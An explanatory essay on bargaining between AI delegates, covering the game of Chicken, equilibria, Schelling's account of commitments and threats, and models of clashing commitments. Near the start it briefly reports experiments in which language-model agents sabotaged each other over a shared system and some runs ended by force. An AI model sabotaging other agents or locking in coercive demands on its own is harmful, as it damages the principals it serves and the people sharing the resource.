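# Threats and commitments in bargaining between AI delegates: Chicken, efficient agreements and surrogate goals

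## The game of Chicken, Pareto efficiency and bargaining through delegates

In delegated bargaining, each party (the principal) has an agent (the delegate) make offers and decisions for it. Governments bargain through diplomats and litigants through lawyers, and firms and individuals have begun to bargain through AI systems. A delegate that can bind itself in advance, by a commitment or a threat, may win its principal a better deal. But if both delegates bind themselves to incompatible demands, both principals may end up worse off than if neither delegate had bound itself.

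Suppose two firms share a cluster of computers. Each has a large job to finish by morning, and the cluster cannot run both at full speed. Each firm has an AI delegate, and the delegates have to settle overnight which job gets priority. Each delegate can insist on priority or give way. If one insists and the other gives way, the first firm finishes early and the second uses the remaining capacity. If both give way, the firms split the machines evenly. If both insist, neither job runs and both firms miss their deadlines.

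The firms are invented, but similar failures occur in experiments. *DPBench* (2026), a test in which several language-model agents claim shared resources at the same time, reports deadlocks in which no agent could proceed. When the agents acted one at a time, four of the six had no deadlocks. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic describes agents that sabotaged each other after receiving incompatible instructions for a shared system. Some runs ended in a truce, while others ended by force or never settled.

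### The payoff table and its equilibria

Game theorists call the firms' situation Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to turn away loses. The two actions are Dare, which means insisting, and Swerve, which means giving way. The payoffs below come from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026). Each cell gives firm A's payoff first and firm B's second, and each firm prefers outcomes where its own number is higher.

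| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| A dares | -9, -9 | 5, 1 |
| A swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

The two sides choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. A strategy is a rule for choosing. A pure strategy picks one action for certain, and a mixed strategy picks at random with fixed probabilities. One action strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does. Neither action dominates in Chicken, because daring gives a higher payoff if the other side swerves (5 rather than 3), but swerving gives a higher payoff if the other side dares (1 rather than −9).

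A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Chicken has two in pure strategies. When A dares and B swerves, A would drop from 5 to 3 by swerving and B would drop from 1 to -9 by daring, so neither gains by changing. The same holds with the roles exchanged. Sharing the machines at (3, 3) is not an equilibrium, since either firm could gain 2 by daring instead. The crash is also not an equilibrium, since either firm could gain 10 by swerving.

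The game also has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. Suppose that B dares with probability p. Daring then gives A an expected payoff of -9p + 5(1 - p), or 5 - 14p, while swerving gives it p + 3(1 - p), or 3 - 2p. A is indifferent between the two when p = 1/6, and by symmetry B is indifferent when A dares with probability 1/6. If both firms dare with this probability, both swerve 25 times in 36, exactly one dares 10 times in 36, and they crash 1 time in 36. Each firm's expected payoff is 3 - 2/6, or about 2.67.

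A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no such change is possible. Every outcome of Chicken except the crash is efficient. In each of the other three cells the payoffs sum to 6, and no cell or lottery over the cells has a larger sum, so one firm can gain only if the other loses. The crash payoffs sum to -18, and moving from there to any other cell helps both firms. The mixed equilibrium is also inefficient, judged by its expected payoffs, because both firms would rather have 3 for certain than 2.67 on average. The even split is efficient but is not a Nash equilibrium, so neither property implies the other.

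### Which equilibrium will the players reach?

Equilibrium selection is the problem of which equilibrium the players will play when a game has several. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* that there is no widely accepted, general procedure for choosing an action when a game has this problem, though some criteria give an answer for particular games. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) notes that a common criterion for Chicken is evolutionary stability, which requires that no rare alternative can spread once a whole population uses a strategy. This criterion selects the mixed equilibrium.

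That answer suits a large population whose members meet at random and cannot tell their roles apart. It is less persuasive for two identifiable firms with a history and different amounts of patience, either of which may have some reason to think the other will give way. The payoffs cannot settle which firm dares, because the table is symmetric and any argument from it for A to dare and B to swerve equally supports the reverse. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Business* (2012) makes a similar point about a variant of Chicken in which the two players together earn more when exactly one of them dares than when both swerve. It concludes that if the players meet only once, they cannot determine who takes which role, and any of the payoffs may occur.

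The danger is miscoordination, in which each side plays its part of a different efficient equilibrium and the result is inefficient. For example, if A dares with (5, 1) in mind and B dares with (1, 5) in mind, they end up with (-9, -9).

The firms could sign a binding contract to toss a fair coin and let the winner dare while the loser swerves. They would then never crash, and each would expect 3. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use an agreement of this kind to show why being able to sign a contract may not be enough. Whether a firm should sign depends on what it expects to happen without the contract. If it thinks the other firm will dare with probability p, it expects 5 - 14p from daring, which exceeds 3 when p is below 1/7. In that case it should refuse the coin toss. Both firms can hold that belief at once, and if both act on it they crash. If both had instead expected the mixed equilibrium,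 in which each dares with probability 1/6, both would have signed. A small difference in expectations therefore determines whether they sign, and there is no agreed theory of which expectation is right.

The firms also can't simply compare their expectations and work out a compromise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that each firm has an incentive to claim that it expects its own favourite equilibrium, whatever it really believes, because a firm that convinces the other it will dare gives the other a reason to swerve.

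### Bargaining as a larger game of Chicken

Bargaining has the same structure, with more outcomes to choose from. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of formal models of conflict, follows the economist Thomas Schelling in stressing that bargainers have both common and opposing interests, since both gain from reaching a deal but each wants the larger share. In its model of a contested territory, if the two sides fight, the winner takes everything and both suffer losses from the war. A side that would win with probability p could instead receive the fraction p of the territory without a fight. If neither side enjoys risk for its own sake, both prefer this division to war. War is therefore never efficient in the model, but it can still occur.

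The simplest formal version of bargaining is the Nash demand game, which John Nash published in 1953. Two players simultaneously demand shares of a resource. If the demands add up to no more than what is available, each player gets its demand. Otherwise, both players receive the disagreement point, which is their payoffs without an agreement. If some of the resource is left over, one possible rule is to split it equally.

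The Chicken table is a small demand game of this kind. Suppose the resource is worth 6 and each player demands either 5 or 1. Demands of 5 and 1 use up the resource exactly and give (5, 1). Two demands of 1 leave 4 over, which the players split equally, so each gets 3. Two demands of 5 exceed the resource, so the players fail to agree and each gets -9.

If the players can now demand any amount from 0 to 6, every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 6 is an equilibrium. A player that asked for more would cause disagreement, and one that asked for less would lose half of the reduction to the other player. All of these equilibria are efficient, but the players rank them in opposite orders. Allowing more possible deals has made the selection problem larger, because there are infinitely many efficient agreements, and agreeing to choose an efficient one rules out none of them.

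### The contrast with the Prisoner's Dilemma

The difficulty is particular to games like Chicken, and changing the payoff when both firms dare removes it. Suppose the cluster then slows down badly but still runs, so that each firm gets 2 instead of -9. Dare now strictly dominates Swerve, because it earns 5 rather than 3 if the other firm swerves, and 2 rather than 1 if the other firm dares. The only equilibrium is for both to dare, at (2, 2), although both would prefer the (3, 3) they would get if both swerved.

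This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, whose two actions are usually called Defect (here Dare) and Cooperate (here Swerve). Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, define its general form by the order of four payoffs: defecting alone earns the most, then mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, and cooperating alone earns the least. Chicken reverses the last two, so mutual daring is the worst outcome for both sides and neither has a dominant action.

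Enforceable agreements make the Prisoner's Dilemma, a famously hard problem, fairly easy to solve because the default outcome is clear. Without an agreement, two rational players would defect, so each can see that agreeing to cooperate raises its payoff from 2 to 3. Both should sign, and each needs to assume only that the other would not have chosen a dominated action.

A contract under which both firms swerve in Chicken gives each a payoff of 3, but whether that is an improvement depends on the outcome it replaces. Each firm gains 12 points relative to the crash and a third of a point relative to the mixed equilibrium. Relative to the equilibrium in which A dares and B swerves, A loses 2 points and B gains 2. The firms can agree that the contract helps both only if they first agree on what would have happened without it, which is what they dispute.

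### What delegation adds

Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate the delegation problem with two countries that would both like to annex a desert where geologists have found oil. If both send soldiers, they fight a ruinous war. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide on its behalf. A parliament could dictate the move, but it trusts the commission's judgment more than its own, so it prefers an instruction such as "make whatever demands you think are best for our country". Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates are better strategists than their principals and serve them faithfully, which sets aside the usual worry that agents have interests of their own.

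Good delegates do not remove the selection problem, since two skilled strategists may still both dare. Delegation also adds a difficulty, because principals who delegated when they could not evaluate the game well may, for the same reason, be unable to estimate how likely the delegates are to play it in each possible way. A firm that does not know how likely its delegate is to get 5, 3, 1 or -9 will find it hard to judge whether to accept a guaranteed 3.

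The principals do control their delegates' instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that each side can see the other's instructions and that the delegates must follow them. A principal can then make its own instruction conditional on the other's, such as "do this if the other side has told its delegate to do the same". Conditional instructions like this are used to look for safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the delegates' game that leave every principal at least as well off no matter how the delegates would have played.

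These assumptions might be more realistic for AI delegates than for human ones. The other side could in principle examine a program's code before talks begin, which it can't do with a diplomat's mind. If the delegate was built by machine learning, the other side might also check how the developer trained it, or read its model specification, the document in which the developer sets out how the model should behave.

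Some of these abilities already exist, as AI systems now negotiate and close deals for people. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had AI delegates trade the belongings of 69 of its employees, following instructions it drew from a short interview with each person. The delegates struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and none went back to its principal for approval. This was a pilot among volunteers from one company, but *Choose Your Agent* (2026) notes that all the major AI providers now offer agents that act without a user's approval at each step. The stakes can be larger in business purchasing. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) observes that when a firm authorises language-model agents to negotiate for it, their offers and concessions directly determine the terms of the contract.

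Binding instructions exist only in limited forms. In *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), an account of its own demonstration, the technology company Cognizant says that it is not yet practical for agents to negotiate binding prices by themselves, because people do not trust them to. In the demonstration, the buyer's side fixes a mandate that nobody can alter afterwards, and ordinary code, rather than a language model, decides whether a seller's bid fits it. The mandate is binding, but the buyer's spending limit stays private, so it is not the public instruction that Oesterheld and Conitzer assume. According to Anthropic, there are also no policy or legal frameworks yet for AI models that transact on people's behalf.

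Reliable ways to show the other side an agent's instructions are still only proposals. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which relays Financial Times reporting from October 2026, Anthropic is considering digitally signed documents that would verify a user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow.

Some experiments use delegates that read each other's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language-model agents write short programs, exchange them and adapt to what they read before play begins. Reading code has not always helped, even when the programs are short. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, but analysing it proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it.

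A commercial language model is far harder to examine than a short program. Duclaux and colleagues call full mutual transparency a strong assumption because, in most practical settings, an outsider can at best query a deployed model without seeing its parameters, or may know only its model family. The model's specification records what the developer intended, so the other side would still need evidence that the model behaves accordingly.

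## How a commitment or threat by one side changes the outcome

The Chicken table has three equilibria and no agreed way to choose among them, but one firm can determine which is played by making itself unable to swerve. Suppose A sets up its delegate to always insist on priority, and shows B the setup before B's delegate acts. B then gets -9 if it dares and 1 if it swerves, so it swerves, and A does better, getting 5, because it gave up the option to swerve.

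*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) builds its account of bargaining on this paradox. In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. If he just says that he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller has little reason to believe him, because the buyer would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more in total than the house is worth to him, so his claim would be true and the seller could check it.

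### What a commitment needs in order to work

The buyer's bet works because the forfeit is larger than anything he could gain by breaking his word. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes a commitment as a penalty that a player attaches to every action except one. In Chicken, if B dares, A gets 10 points more by swerving than by crashing, so A needs a penalty of more than 10 for swerving. With a penalty of 8, A would get -7 by swerving against a daring B and -9 by crashing. B could see that A would still swerve, and would dare. Dutta (2024) formally models bargaining in which concessions are costly. In equilibrium, the two sides either make compatible demands and agree at once, or make incompatible demands and reach a deal only after a delay and a costly concession.

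The penalty also has to be hard to cancel. The seller of the house could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The third party collects nothing if the house sells at that price, so it gains by accepting. Schelling concludes that a contract of this kind mainly moves the negotiation to someone who may be harder to reach or less inclined to give in. Bets with many people would be safer, since the seller would have to find and pay all of them. A software delegate has the same weakness if A's staff can change its settings overnight, because B can then ignore the delegate and telephone the staff.

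Negotiators who have no suitable contract often stake their reputation instead. Schelling suggests that union officials stir up their members before wage talks partly for this reason. If the members believe that only an incompetent negotiator would accept less than $2, the officials may lose their jobs by accepting $1.60, and the management knows it. The tactic requires publicity, because the members have to see both the demand and the final terms. It also favours a party with many other negotiations ahead of it, which can argue that a concession now would weaken its position in those.

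Even a firm commitment achieves nothing unless the other side learns of it in time. If A secretly removes its option to swerve while B still thinks A will probably give way, B dares and both firms get -9. Because the spending limit in Cognizant's demonstration is private, it cannot influence a seller in the way that the buyer's bet does. A party that cannot receive messages has an advantage if the other side knows this, because the other side cannot get it to drop its commitment by announcing one of its own.

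The last requirement is that the other side can still respond. Schelling compares a commitment to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns who was last able to prevent an accident. A driver who visibly speeds up until he can't stop leaves that chance to the other driver. The commitment fails if the other driver isn't looking, doesn't understand, or has no brakes. A commitment in a negotiation also fails if it demands more than the other side can concede, or if the other negotiator can't control the people he represents. If B has also bound itself to dare, neither firm can prevent the crash.

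### Commitments, threats, promises and warnings

Schelling's distinctions are easiest to see if the firms move in turn. Suppose B's delegate files its claim on the cluster first and A's delegate then replies. If nobody can make a commitment, B dares, because it knows that A will then prefer 1 to -9. There are four statements that A might want to make beforehand:

- "I will dare whatever you do" is an ordinary commitment. It fixes A's action in advance and gives A the same advantage as moving first.
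- "If you dare, I will dare" is a threat. It fixes a reaction that A would rather avoid, since crashing costs A 10 points more than giving way.
- "If you swerve, I will dare" is a warning. A would do this anyway, because it earns 5 instead of 3, so the statement only informs B of A's interests.
- "If you swerve, I will swerve" is a promise. A would give up 2 points to keep it, and B would gain 2.

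If B believes the threat and the warning, it swerves and the result is (5, 1). If B believes the threat and the promise, it also swerves, but the result is (3, 3).

People call some warnings "threats". Schelling says that a landowner who tells a trespasser he will call the police is giving a warning, since he would want to call them anyway, while a landowner who says he will shoot is making a threat. A speaker can make a warning credible by showing what its interests are, but to make a threat credible it has to change them. Once B has dared, A's threat can no longer deter it, and A would only hurt itself by carrying it out. If B can work this out in advance, it will ignore the threat unless A has already arranged to have no better choice.

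Promises face a similar problem, but Schelling suggests that they differ from threats in who controls the commitment. The recipient of a promise can enforce it or release the other party from it. Schelling's example is a company's legal "right" to be sued, which seems worthless until the company has to convince a lender that it will repay a loan. The target of a threat must not be able to release the threatener, because it would always do so.

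Threats and promises often have to go together. A government that threatens to hunt down spies at any cost must also promise immunity to those who come forward, because otherwise they would have no reason to. Schelling therefore treats threats and promises as aspects of one tactic, in which a party makes its own behaviour depend on what the other side does.

Schelling also rejects a view he attributes to the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the target more than the threatener. A rational target that believes the threat compares only its own two outcomes. In Chicken, a crash hurts both firms equally, yet the firm that commits first gets its way. Schelling grants that the threatener's own losses matter if the threat may fail by mistake. If B overlooks A's commitment with probability e, A can expect 5 - 14e from making it, which is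 more than the 3 from an even split only if e is below 1/7.

A threat also has to be precise. If A threatens to retaliate against "unreasonable" use of the cluster, both firms will have an incentive to decide afterwards that B's use was reasonable. Schelling recommends attaching threats to acts that everyone can observe and, where possible, dividing each threat into small steps. A donor who threatens to end all aid to a country that misuses it may not be believed, because ending the aid would hurt both sides badly. A threat to make a small cut for each small misuse is more believable, and the first few cuts are evidence that more will follow.

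### How likely must the threat seem?

A victim may concede to a threat without being certain that the threatener will carry it out. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, Ellsberg models coercion as a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept the result or punish. Punishing usually hurts the threatener too, so it must make punishment plausible enough. Ellsberg lists four ways to do this: the threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational.

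How plausible a threat must be to succeed depends on the victim's payoffs. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) works out a similar threshold for a related problem, in which a nuclear power must decide whether to attack first or wait. Waiting is better if the enemy also waits, but leads to the worst result if the enemy attacks. He defines the "critical risk" as the probability of an enemy attack at which both options are equally good. A government that thinks an attack is more likely than this prefers to strike first.

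The same calculation applies to Chicken. B should swerve if it thinks the probability that A will dare is above 1/6. This critical level is the probability of daring in the mixed equilibrium, because that probability makes B indifferent between its two actions. It can also be calculated from B's payoffs. Compared with swerving, daring gains B 2 points if A swerves and loses it 10 points if A dares, so the critical level is 2/(2 + 10), or 1/6.

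The critical level changes with B's payoffs. Each row below changes one payoff and leaves the others as they were.

| B's payoffs | Gain from daring if A swerves | Loss from daring if A dares | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 2 | 10 | 1/6 |
| Crash gives -19 | 2 | 20 | 1/11 |
| Crash gives -1 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Daring alone gives 9 | 6 | 10 | 3/8 |
| Swerving alone gives -3 | 2 | 6 | 1/4 |

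B is easier to coerce when a crash is worse for B, and harder to coerce when the prize for daring is larger or conceding is more painful. If B's crash payoff rises to 1, the critical level reaches 100%. If the crash payoff is above 1, the game is the Prisoner's Dilemma and no threat to dare can make B swerve. A's own payoff from a crash affects B's decision only through B's estimate of how likely A is to dare.

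The probability of punishment above which B should concede is also lower when A demands less. If the firms move in turn and A will take priority once B swerves, B gets only 1 for conceding, so it should concede if the probability that A punishes defiance is above 4/14, or 2/7. If A instead makes a binding promise to share the machines, B gets 3 for conceding and the threshold halves to 2/14, or 1/7.

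A threat need not be certain to work, so a threatener may prefer to threaten a risk of disaster. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *'We Haven’t Got But One More Day'*, describe brinkmanship as a threat that leaves part of the outcome to chance. The risk must be large enough to make the other side back down, but small enough for the threatener to tolerate. Suppose A sets up a device that makes it dare with probability 0.3 if B dares, and swerve otherwise. B then expects 0.8 from daring and 1 from swerving, so it should swerve. If B dares anyway, A's expected payoff is -2, instead of the -9 it would get if it had threatened to dare with certainty. The tactic relies on A setting the risk accurately, which may be difficult in a crisis. Dixit and colleagues argue that both sides lost control of the risk during the Cuban missile crisis.

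### Delegates as commitment devices

A principal who can't credibly bind itself may be able to appoint an agent who will not back down. Schelling describes two ways to do this. The principal can give its agent instructions that are hard to change and that the other side can see. For example, American trade negotiators are in a stronger position if a law limits what they may concede and Congress will not meet again in time to change it. The principal can also hire an agent with different incentives. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more credibly than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. Schelling also gives the example of extortionists who employ thugs and sadists, who are clearly willing to carry out a threat.

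In the cluster example, A could pay its delegate a fee for every night the delegate insists on priority, whatever happens to the jobs. Daring is then the delegate's dominant action, even though A would lose 9 points in a crash. If B sees the contract and is still free to swerve, A gets 5 points minus the fee.

Delegation can also protect a principal from threats. A business that leaves debt collection to an agency isn't there to hear the debtors' pleas and threats. A negotiator with authority to discuss only one tariff can't give in to a threat about another.

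These examples assume that the other side can observe the delegate's terms. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) study a game in which principals sign contracts with their agents, who then play. They assume that the contracts are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. They show that every Pareto-efficient outcome of the original game can become the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with delegates. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the players' strategies remain in equilibrium from every later point in the game, which excludes empty threats.

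Delegation can therefore support cooperation as well as coercion. For example, both firms could reward their delegates for swerving against a delegate that swerves and for daring against one that dares. A firm that then switched to a delegate certain to dare would get -9 instead of 3. These simple contracts support the even split but do not guarantee it, since both delegates might also dare. The theorem is stronger because it shows that suitable contracts can rule out every other equilibrium. But it does not determine which efficient outcome the principals will aim for, and A would still prefer contracts that lead to (5, 1). The principals therefore face the equilibrium selection problem again when they choose their contracts.

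The economist Michael Katz showed in 1991 that delegation loses most of its strategic effect if the other side cannot see the contracts. If B can't see A's contract, B's behaviour can't depend on it, so A gains nothing from signing a contract that would make its delegate act against A's interests. Some effect can survive when the players move in turn. Suppose B moves first and believes that A's contract makes its delegate dare if B dares. B swerves, A's delegate takes priority, and A has no reason to regret the contract because the clause that would have hurt A never applied. B's belief is consistent with A's behaviour, but so is the belief that A signed no such contract, in which case B dares and gets 5. A threat in a hidden contract can therefore work, but A has no way to make B believe in it.

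If A and its delegate can rewrite their contract, they would both gain from doing so once B has dared. A would buy out the delegate's fee and tell it to swerve. If B expects this, the contract does not deter it. The effect of renegotiation depends on its timing. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* analyses two competing firms whose owners can renegotiate their managers' contracts before these become common knowledge. In that model, the contracts keep their strategic value and there are many more equilibria, one of which gives the two firms the largest joint profit.

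### Refusing all threats

If threats work because targets concede, a target might do better with a policy of never conceding. Suppose the firms would otherwise share the machines and get 3 each, and A is considering an irrevocable commitment to dare. If B would concede with probability r, A's expected payoff from daring is 5r - 9(1 - r), or 14r - 9, which is more than 3 only if r is above 6/7. If A does this calculation, it will leave B alone when it thinks B's chance of refusing is above 1/7. A reputation for always refusing would therefore deter A without B ever having to refuse.

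The policy is itself a commitment to do something that lowers B's own payoff. Once A has bound itself to dare, B gets 1 by conceding and -9 by refusing, so a B that considers only the present case will concede. B's policy therefore needs to be as firm and as visible as A's threat, and, as Schelling insists, A has to learn of it before committing itself. He notes that banks use time locks on their vaults to deter threats in this way, since threatening a clerk who can't open the door is useless.

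The policy of refusing does not deter a threatener that does not notice it. A delegate that sends the same demand to every counterpart, without checking how each responds to threats, will still make its demand. The policy also does not deter a threatener that gains from carrying out the threat, perhaps because it wants to frighten others. In both cases B loses 10 points by refusing.

A threatener who has already committed itself cannot be deterred either, but a defender of the policy can reply that B should consider all the threats it may face, not just the current one. Each threat that B prevents saves it 2 points, the difference between an even split and conceding. A refusal that loses B 10 points is therefore worthwhile if it prevents more than five later threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* likewise notes that the signal a target's response sends to others can matter in practice,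 although a model of a single encounter leaves it out.

History offers some support for this reply. The English king Ethelred paid Danish invaders to leave, and Kipling's poem about the payments warns that those who pay never get rid of the Dane. Baliga and Sjöström use "Ethelred's trap" to describe cases in which paying an opponent makes it stronger and hence more dangerous, so a government may prefer to fight. But their survey also reports models in which a series of short-term deals avoids war, if the opponent can keep short-term promises and its power grows smoothly with its wealth. Whether conceding invites further threats therefore depends on conditions such as these.

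Defenders of refusing threats can also argue that an agent should choose its policy before any threat arises, when refusing would still do it little harm because nobody has committed to anything. A threatener who could predict the policy would then have no reason to commit. But a threatener can reason in the same way. Before it has learned anything about B, it can adopt a policy of daring whatever B does, and expect B to see this and give way. Because both sides can use the argument for committing early, it does not establish which of them should yield.

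The two sides may also disagree about what counts as a threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion and bargaining over gains from trade have the same payoff structure, since in both the parties negotiate over a payment that leaves them better off than the worst outcome. Telling them apart requires a baseline, the outcome the target is entitled to expect if it pays nothing. If the baseline in Chicken is the even split, a firm that demands priority is threatening the other. But A may think it is entitled to priority because it paid for more of the machines. It would then see its own insistence as ordinary use of the cluster and B's refusal to swerve as the threat. Refusing to give way to a daring opponent in Chicken means daring too, so if both firms sincerely refuse to give in to threats but judge them from different baselines, they crash.

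One response is to choose a baseline that both sides would recognise. *Duller blackmail definitions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a blackmailer who holds compromising letters. Releasing them would cost the blackmailer something and harm the victim, so destroying them leaves a gain to divide. According to the post, the obvious division is for the blackmailer to destroy the letters and ask for nothing, and a demand for money seems like blackmail because it goes beyond this. The post suggests that an agent should always insist on a fair share, where "fair" loosely means a Schelling point of this kind, an outcome that stands out to both sides without discussion. This works well for the letters, and it would also work for two firms in identical positions, since the even split stands out. But if one firm has paid for more of the machines and the other has the more urgent job, each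 will see a different division as fair, and both will hold out if they follow the rule.

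## How both sides come to lock in incompatible demands

To work, a commitment has to reach the other side in time. If both sides can commit and news travels slowly, each may bind itself before hearing from the other. Baliga and Sjöström quote Schelling's example of a negotiation by letter, in which an offer binds the sender as soon as it is signed. If both parties sign before either letter arrives, there is no sale, and neither can make another offer.

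The same thing could happen to two AI systems. Suppose A and B must divide a resource, and each will hand the talks over to a newer system that it helps to train. Each can train this successor never to accept less than 60%. If A does this and B finds out before committing its own successor, B does best to settle for 40%, so each side wants to commit first. But it takes three days to inspect a successor and confirm how it will behave. A commits its successor on Monday, and B, not yet knowing this, commits its own on Tuesday. By Friday both inspections are complete, and both sides know that their successors' demands add up to 120%.

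A gained nothing by committing a day earlier. Committing first helps only if the other side can verify the commitment before making its own; otherwise, the two commitments clash.

The Chicken payoffs fit this case if each percentage point of the resource is worth 0.2. An even split gives each side 3, a 60% share gives 5 and a 40% share gives 1. Conflict gives each side -9, slightly worse than the -7 from receiving none of the resource. Suppose each side thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will commit to 60%. Committing (daring) then has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (-9) = 3.6, compared with 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 for holding back (swerving). Both sides therefore commit and get -9.

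Each side reasoned soundly from mistaken beliefs. Each gave a 10% chance to something that did happen, but may have had good evidence for that estimate. For example, nine in ten of its earlier counterparts may have held back. Neither side could have learned from the payoff table that this counterpart was different.

Governments have made similar mistakes. Baliga and Sjöström cite the historian Higonnet's account of the Ohio River Valley in the 1750s, where France and Britain sent expeditions and built forts to establish their claims. According to Higonnet, neither government wanted a war, but local commanders clashed and then neither side could back down.

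### How much conflict do economic models predict?

Vincent Crawford modelled this kind of failure in 1982. Two bargainers announce demands, and each then learns privately how much it would lose by backing down. If the demands clash, a bargainer that would lose little gives way and one that would lose a lot holds firm. Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) summarises the result as showing that disagreement is possible, and that every equilibrium includes some chance of it if large losses are unlikely.

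Conflict is unavoidable even when commitments usually fail, because attempting a commitment is safer if the other side's will probably fail. In the simplest version of the model, each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability q. Suppose that in Chicken each side can try to bind itself to dare, and that they split the resource evenly if neither is bound. If B makes an attempt, A's expected payoff is 3 - 12q² if it also makes one and 3 - 2q if it holds back, so A should make the attempt if q is below 1/6. If B holds back, A gains from an attempt whatever q is. With q at 0.1, both sides try, they crash 1 time in 100, and each expects 2.88 instead of the 3 it would get if neither tried.

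Conflict can be much more frequent if the bargainers also choose how much to demand. Baliga and Sjöström report that Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen studied this case in 2008, using a model in which each attempt to commit slightly lowers the bargainer's payoff. Both sides try to commit, and each demands the most that an uncommitted opponent would accept. Each attempt succeeds with probability q, so the probability that both succeed and war follows is q².

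Suppose each side starts with 50 and would get 20 from a war. An uncommitted side will accept 20, so each side demands 80. If attempts to commit succeed half the time, the payoffs before deducting the cost of an attempt are as follows:

| | Other side attempts | Other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt a commitment | 42.5 | 65 |
| Hold back | 35 | 50 |

Each side does better by attempting a commitment, whatever the other side does, if the attempt lowers its payoff by less than 7.5. The game has become a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both sides attempt a commitment and war breaks out a quarter of the time, though both would be better off if neither had tried. In Chicken, fear of a crash makes a side hold back once q is above 1/6. Fear of conflict has no such effect here, because accepting the opponent's demand is no better than fighting. If attempts never fail, Ellingsen and Miettinen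 find three possible outcomes. In two of them one side takes the whole gain from agreement, and in the third there is a high probability of conflict.

Baliga and Sjöström analyse a version in which each side alone knows how much it would lose by attempting a commitment. They find that making war more destructive makes it more likely, because an uncommitted side will concede more to avoid a worse war, which raises the reward for committing. The two sides could avoid this by agreeing beforehand to make no commitments, but Baliga and Sjöström rule out such an agreement because Schelling regarded commitment tactics as part of bargaining itself.

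Other models predict delay instead of a final breakdown. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments lapse at random times, and a negotiator can then make a new one. Both sides begin with incompatible offers and reach agreement once one side's commitment lapses. The sooner commitments tend to lapse, the more equal the terms are.

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) instead assume that each bargainer has a small chance of being a stubborn type, who always demands a fixed share and never accepts less. A rational bargainer can imitate a stubborn one in the hope that the other side will give in. If the two sides make incompatible demands, the talks become a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to concede.

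In their formula, if the first side demands a fraction a of the resource, the second demands b, and the second loses value at rate r by waiting, the first side concedes at rate r(1 - a)/(a + b - 1). At this rate, the second side's expected gain from a concession exactly offsets what it loses by waiting. If both sides demand 60% and lose 5% a month, each concedes at a rate of 10% a month. If each has a 1% chance of being stubborn, concessions can continue for about 46 months, after which anyone still holding out must be stubborn. A typical dispute ends after about five months. After accounting for the losses from waiting, a rational bargainer expects only 40%, the same as it would have had by conceding on the first day.

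A does better by demanding less. If A demands 50% against B's 60%, and each still has a 1% chance of being stubborn, the formula implies that B gives in immediately about 60% of the time. A then expects about 46%. If the chance of stubbornness is 1 in 100,000, B gives in immediately 90% of the time. Abreu and Gul prove that as stubborn types become very rare, delay and waste disappear. If there are also many kinds of stubborn type, with different demands, the more patient side gets the larger share.

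Abreu and Gul's result depends on rational bargainers remaining free to concede. If A trains a successor that will never accept less than 60%, A becomes a stubborn type. In Abreu and Gul's model, two stubborn types with incompatible demands never agree, but they very rarely meet. If each side has a 1% chance of being stubborn, the probability that both are is 1 in 10,000. When rational agents can make themselves stubborn, two stubborn types may meet much more often.

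### Commitments that bargainers can revoke at a cost

In Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, two sides that make incompatible demands can each stick to their own demand or accept the other's offer. A side that accepts incurs a penalty that grows with the amount it concedes. If both stick, they make new demands in another round, but the resource is then worth less to them.

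Suppose both sides demand 60%, a side that concedes loses one extra point for each percentage point it gives up, and a round of delay destroys a tenth of the value. A side that concedes drops from 60 to 40, then loses another 20 points, which leaves it with 20. If both expect an even split in the next round, each expects 45 from holding firm. Both therefore hold firm and lose a tenth of the value to delay.

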